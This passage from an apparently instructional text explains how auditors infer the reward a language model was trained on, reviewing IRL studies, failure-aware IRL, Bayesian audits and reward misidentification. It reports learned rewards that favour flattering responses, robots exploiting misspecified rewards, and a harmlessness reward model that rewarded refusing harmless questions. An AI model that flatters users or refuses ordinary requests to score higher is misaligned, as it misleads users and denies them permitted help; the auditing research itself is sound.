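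A single comparison can help much more. Suppose a person says that delivering over bare floor is at least as good as loitering on carpet. Then c is at most 0.5 and the difference lies between 0 and 1. Rob-ReL would estimate the difference as 0.5, with a maximum error of 0.5. Delivering is at least as good as loitering under every remaining reward, so a worst-case planner would deliver every time, even though the size of the advantage is still uncertain.

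## Recovering rewards from language models

A single comparison settled more for the delivery robot's designer than extra demonstrations could. Comparisons are also the usual source of rewards for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews this kind of training as a form of IRL. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how to learn a reward and a policy together from demonstrations.

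Some researchers take a language model trained with RLHF and try to infer the reward used to train it. An auditor could use the inferred reward to check what a developer had trained the model to do.

### Pairs of responses

The usual setup has one step, in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, collect one response to each prompt from the trained model and one from the base model it started as. They treat the trained model's response, o⁺, as preferred and the base model's, o⁻, as rejected. A fixed network maps each response o to a list of numerical features, h(o), so the simplest reward is R(o) = θ · h(o) with weights θ.

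Since there are no later states to plan for, both max-margin and maximum entropy IRL reduce to a loss on the difference

Δ = R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)

The max-margin loss is max(0, M − Δ), which is zero once the preferred response leads by M. Maximum entropy makes each response's probability proportional to exp(R/τ), where τ is the temperature. With two responses, the preferred one has probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/τ)), so the loss is

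log(1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice. With M = 0.8 and τ = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a loss of about 0.60 under both methods. A lead of 3 gives a loss of zero under max-margin but 0.05 under maximum entropy, so maximum entropy keeps widening the lead, as it did for the delivery robot.

There is a good reason to expect this to work. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), ideal RLHF multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp(R/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model. Taking logarithms gives

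R(p, o) = λ log(π(o | p) / π₀(o | p)) + c(p)

where p is the prompt, π the trained model, π₀ the base model, and c(p) comes from the rescaling. The best way to guess which of two responses came from the trained model is to compare these log ratios. With unlimited pairs and a flexible enough reward, the maximum entropy loss therefore recovers R up to its scale and c(p).

The inferred reward is a classifier, like GAIL's discriminator. But it compares the trained model with a fixed base model, so it doesn't become constant when training succeeds. However, any side effect of training that helps distinguish the two models, such as a change in length or style, also affects the reward.

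### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding any amount c(p) that depends only on the prompt leaves Δ unchanged, because both responses share the prompt. This doesn't affect the choice between responses to one prompt, but it matters for an auditor who wants a single cutoff for acceptable text across all prompts. Patel and colleagues score the response alone, which leaves only one undetermined constant, and they choose the cutoff that maximizes accuracy on the training set. But a reward that ignores the prompt can't measure whether a response answers it.

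Adding a constant to every reward can change the best behavior when runs vary in length, as it can with GAIL's rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward raises the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the predicted preference between them stays the same. But the agent now gains 1 point per step, so its best policy is to avoid the goal. Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiments.

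A chatbot that holds a conversation could have the same problem. Suppose a complete answer is worth 1 and each unnecessary question before it is worth −0.2. Answering at once earns 1, while asking three questions first earns 0.4. If the inferred reward is 0.5 too high for every response, the totals become 1.5 and 2.4, so asking the questions first scores higher. Comparisons between single responses to the same prompt can't reveal the error. They also contain no information about how much to discount later rewards, as Knox and colleagues point out.

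Knox and colleagues propose modeling people as judging a segment by its regret, or how far its decisions fall short of the best ones, instead of by its total reward. If adding a constant to the reward changes the best policy, it then changes the preferences too. They proved that unlimited preferences of this kind determine the optimal policies. In a delivery game, their model also predicted people's choices between segments better than the usual model did. The model assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is harder for a long answer on an unfamiliar subject.

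### Recovering a known reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested max-margin IRL on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They first trained the models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew which reward IRL should recover. The inferred rewards classified 84% and 89% of held-out sentences correctly.

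The learner's expert examples were non-toxic outputs and its alternatives were toxic ones. This made its task considerably easier, because the outputs were already sorted by the difference it had to find. An auditor who didn't suspect that a model had learned to flatter its users wouldn't know to sort its outputs by flattery.

Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new models on the inferred rewards. For the 70M model, the probability of toxic output was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after RLHF with the original reward and 6.2% after RLHF with the inferred one. For the 410M model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The 70M result is encouraging, but the original reward barely changed the 410M model, so the similar result there is weak evidence for the inferred reward.

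Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards performed about equally well as classifiers but gave quite different scores. Some mainly penalized toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Part of this difference may come from the undetermined constant, since shifting all the scores by the same amount turns one pattern into the other. They see the variety as a strength because developers can choose the reward that suits their needs. This is reasonable for training a new model, but an auditor wants to know which reward the original developer used.

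### Learning from failures

Patel and colleagues argue that the learner gains little from most pairs because they are too easy. Their failure-aware IRL concentrates on failures, pairs whose Δ is below a threshold because the reward ranks them wrongly or scores the two responses nearly equally. If toxicity labels are available, a response whose score has the wrong sign also counts as a failure. The version without labels begins by treating 20% of pairs as failures and reduces this share to zero over 100 rounds.

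The reward is the sum of a base part trained on all pairs and a correction trained only on failures. Failures also incur an extra loss with a larger required margin or a lower temperature. The weight on this loss starts at 10 and decays during training, and a further penalty keeps the correction small. For example, if the normal margin is 0.8 and the margin for failures is 1.5, a failed pair with Δ = 0.1 has a normal loss of 0.7 and an initial extra loss of 10 × 1.4 = 14. It therefore contributes much more to the total loss than pairs that already meet their margins.

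Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter constraints shrink the feasible set, and conclude that the reward becomes less ambiguous. In the max-margin version, this reduces ambiguity less than it seems to, because any reward that ranks every pair correctly can satisfy any margin if it is multiplied by a large enough number. The constraints therefore exclude only patterns of scores that give the two responses in a failure exactly the same score. The true reward may have such a tie, just as the delivery robot's true reward had no margin between two equally good routes. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake a real tie for an error.

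They trained four models with 135 to 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text, again with a known classifier as the reward. They collected 20,000 pairs for each model, using prompts likely to produce toxic text. The baselines were ordinary max-margin and maximum entropy IRL. The table gives the results for Pythia-410M. F1 combines precision and recall, and AUC is the chance that the reward scores a random positive example above a random negative one. STARC, for which lower is better, measures distance from the true reward, ignoring shifts and changes of scale.

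| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Max-margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Max-margin, failures from small Δ | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from small Δ | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

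The best classifier is the maximum entropy version that finds failures without labels, but its reward is further from the true one than either baseline's. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels has the lowest STARC distance, which contradicts this result. They also report less variation between training runs, although the spread in STARC distance is larger for all four failure-aware versions. The distance is probably greater because the method forces apart responses that the true reward scores almost equally. The versions with labels got closer to the true reward, but an auditor can produce such labels only after guessing the objective.

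The method is still useful for classification. The maximum entropy version without labels classified about 82.5% of 10,000 human-labeled comments correctly, compared with 77.0% for ordinary maximum entropy. When Patel and colleagues trained SmolLM2-360M on rewards inferred by failure-aware IRL, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. The advantage disappeared when few pairs contrasted a toxic response with a non-toxic one.

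### Bayesian audits and newer methods

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They start with a bell-shaped prior centered on zero for each weight and update it using the Bradley-Terry model. They add the pairs in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The largest model they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, has 8 billion parameters.

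On Llama-3.2-1B, the inferred reward ranked 76.0% of pairs correctly after one round and 75.2% after five, but the posterior was far narrower after five. Bou and colleagues then used the average rewards to train the base model. The reward from the first round led to fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words because they have almost no content. Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

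This is good evidence that ranking accuracy can miss differences that matter in training, but weaker evidence that a narrow posterior means a correct reward. If every preferred response is both less toxic and shorter, more pairs will make the learner more confident without showing whether toxicity or length matters. In another test, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts. The posterior's uncertainty detected the affected outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, while a toxicity classifier did little better than chance. But this uncertainty closely tracked how unfamiliar a text was, so it may not detect an irrelevant feature that is common in the training pairs.

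*LC-ERD* (2026) infers a reward from a language model's logits, the raw scores that determine the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word). It treats these scores as the values Q in the softened planning equations and solves them for the reward. Adding the same number to every logit at one point in a text doesn't affect the probabilities, but it changes the inferred reward by potential shaping, so the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues described remains.

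An auditor can avoid some of these problems if the developer shares more than the finished model. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) use the reward scores and copies of the model saved during training. They use another language model to examine how responses changed and propose objectives in plain language. The method keeps the objective that best explains the part of the reward not yet explained, then repeats the search. It captured over 90% of the behavior of popular open-source reward models. In a safety case study, it found that training had made a model more willing to discuss illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected. Unlike IRL, which tries to find a hidden reward, this method explains a reward that the auditor already has.

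### Accurate rankings and bad behavior

Agreement with held-out preferences shows that a reward can rank new pairs like those it was trained on, but not what happens when a policy is trained to maximize it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared the two on three simulated robot tasks. They trained each reward on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward, then trained a policy on the learned reward.

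| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each learned reward scored the failed policy above the successful one, so the training algorithm did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward favored a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. Both quantities fall as the spoon approaches the mouth, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past it and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the reward slightly favored fast joint movement, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

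Removing irrelevant features greatly improved the reaching robot, but not the feeding robot, whose misleading feature was relevant to the task. Random errors in the preferences made the policies much worse, even though test accuracy was sometimes as high as without errors. When the feeding reward's inputs didn't include the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. Tien and colleagues also penalized the policy for leaving the training data, but this made performance worse.

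*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion. Suppose, for example, that a language model can give a plain response, acceptable to 80% of users, or a flattering one, acceptable to 50%. The reward is 0.6 times the share of users who find the response acceptable, plus 0.4 if it is flattering, so the plain response scores 0.48 and the flattering one 0.70. If the base model gives each response half the time and λ is 0.1, the formula for ideal RLHF raises the probability of the flattering response to 90%, and average acceptability falls from 65% to 53%.

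More recent work on language models has found similar problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that held-out accuracy is not enough because optimization changes which responses the model produces. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) measured how well several reward models ranked responses in RewardBench2, a standard test set, and then trained language models with those reward models. Higher accuracy on the test tended to go with worse language models. Accuracy on the prompts used for training was a better guide.

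*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward model for harmlessness that gave high scores for refusing harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A separate reward model not used in training penalized the same refusals. The two models didn't conflict in this way on a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing was the right response, so testing on those prompts alone would have missed the error.
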